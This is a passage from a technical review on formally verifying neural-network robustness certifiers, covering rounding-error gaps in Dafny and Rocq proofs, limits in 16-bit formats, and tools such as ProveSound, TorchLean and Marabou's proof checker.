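The Dafny certifier's code is proved correct, but the proof assumes that the network runs in exact arithmetic. The Rocq proof assistant checked the theory of rounding behind Murray's certifier, but the program that produced the figures is about 2,000 lines of unverified Python. Nobody has yet combined proved code and a checked theory of rounding in one program, although Murray names this as future work.

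The Python's exact-arithmetic core reproduces the Dafny certifier's outputs on all three image networks, which is some evidence that it is correct. The floating-point part has no such reference, so confidence in it depends on the author's audit and on tests against known counterexamples. Murray used the AI systems Claude Code and ChatGPT throughout, including for the Python, which no proof checker verifies, and for the Rocq proofs. Their use matters little for the proofs, because Rocq checks a proof the same way whoever wrote it, and a person needs to review only the definitions, axioms and theorem statements.

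The Rocq development adds ten axioms, all standard properties of the spectral norm. Its hardware assumptions are more likely to fail in practice. The development assumes that each operation rounds to the nearest value and that very small results keep reduced precision. Murray found that TensorFlow's float32 inference replaces those results with zero, and therefore avoided TensorFlow. An appendix extends the theory to this behaviour, but Rocq has not checked the extension. This gap is unlikely to change a verdict because the extra error is minute in float32, but a claim of proof still requires closing it.

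The order of additions matters less, because the pen-and-paper proof of the error bound holds for any order, although the Rocq version fixes one. The bound should therefore cover environments that differ only in summation order, one of the triggers that Szász and colleagues used. The theory does not cover fused operations, specialised GPU routines, activation functions that introduce their own rounding error (such as tanh), or networks with residual connections or separate batch normalisation layers.

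### Low precision and large networks

Whether a certificate is true depends on the precision used at inference, not in training. Murray's certifier certified nothing in float16, in any mode, because the bound becomes useless once the number of inputs to a layer times the format's relative rounding error reaches 1. The program then rejects the network.

For float16 the limit is 2,048 inputs, which the CIFAR-10 network exceeds with 3,072. By the same formula, the limit for bfloat16, a 16-bit format with eight significant bits, would be 256 inputs. The bound becomes too loose to certify anything well before the number of inputs reaches the limit.

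Lipschitz certification is moving to much larger networks. Murray cites LipNeXt (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) as scaling it to a billion parameters, but does not include LipNeXt among the few methods that account for rounding in the network. The largest network in Murray's own evaluation has about four million weights. On HIGGS, increasing only the width, from 128 to 1,024 neurons per layer, raised the loss in certified share from 0.42 to 5.93 points, though measurements recovered about four fifths of that loss.

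A network might behave better if every layer had a Lipschitz constant of 1, which is the most common design according to Brau and colleagues. Errors from earlier layers would then pass through without much amplification, and the total would grow roughly by addition. This is inferred from the formula for D, and nobody has measured it on a network of LipNeXt's size. Many accelerators also multiply in 16 bits and add in 32, which reduces the error considerably. Murray proposes to model this mixed-precision arithmetic next, which is probably the most important step for large networks because they often run in 16-bit formats.

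None of this shows that published certificates for large networks are false. There was no practical effect on naturally trained float32 networks. The counterexamples for a 16-bit network are a reason for more caution, because they occur at radii up to 0.009, a sixteenth of the standard CIFAR-10 radius.

### Proofs for interval and CROWN rules

The proofs above concern Lipschitz certificates. For methods that pass bounds from layer to layer, it is natural to prove the rule for each type of layer. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) presents ProveSound, a procedure that either proves a rule written in the ConstraintFlow language sound or finds a bug in it. ProveSound uses a symbolic network that represents any actual one, so a single proof covers networks with any number of layers and millions of weights per layer.

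ProveSound proves that the rule is sound as written in ConstraintFlow. The proof does not cover a library that implements the same rule by hand in PyTorch. The pooling fault in auto_LiRPA was an implementation error of this kind, since the correct rule for average pooling was known but the code ignored one of the layer's settings. A developer benefits fully from the proof only if the program that runs is generated from the ConstraintFlow code that ProveSound checked.

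Such a checker also lets a system accept rules from an unreliable source. In *Cost-Driven Synthesis of Sound Abstract Interpreters*, a language model proposes a rule for a given operation, a second model repairs errors in it, and the checker tests whether it is sound. If it isn't, the first model gets a counterexample and a score for how far the rule is from soundness, and tries again. The search ends when it finds a sound rule or reaches a fixed number of attempts. Bad proposals can waste time, but the checker accepts an unsound rule only if the checker itself is wrong.

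*TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) addresses differences between the rule and the running network. It defines the network in Lean, a proof assistant that is also a programming language, and uses the same description of each layer to run the network, differentiate it and bound it with IBP or CROWN. This is meant to prevent the faults that arise when a certifier and a deployed network differ in padding, preprocessing, or whether the network is in training mode. The shape of every array is part of its type, so a program with mismatched shapes doesn't compile. Shape checking alone would miss a wrong pooling stride that happens to give the right output shape, but the certifier and the network would still use the same stride because they share one description of the layer.

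One of their theorems, directly relevant to certified training, shows that for supported networks, backpropagation computes the true derivative of the function the description defines, provided each operation's own derivative is correct. Like a gradient check, the theorem doesn't show that the function is a valid bound.

The guarantee does not cover the fast CUDA routines used for training on a GPU, which George and colleagues treat as "runtime interfaces, not as silently verified code". Lean does check certificates from outside programs against its own description of the network before accepting them.

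Checking certificates in this way lets us rely on a small checker instead of the large program that produced them, provided someone has verified the checker. Marabou produces proofs of its results, but *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* points out that the checker for those proofs is C++ code that uses floating-point arithmetic.
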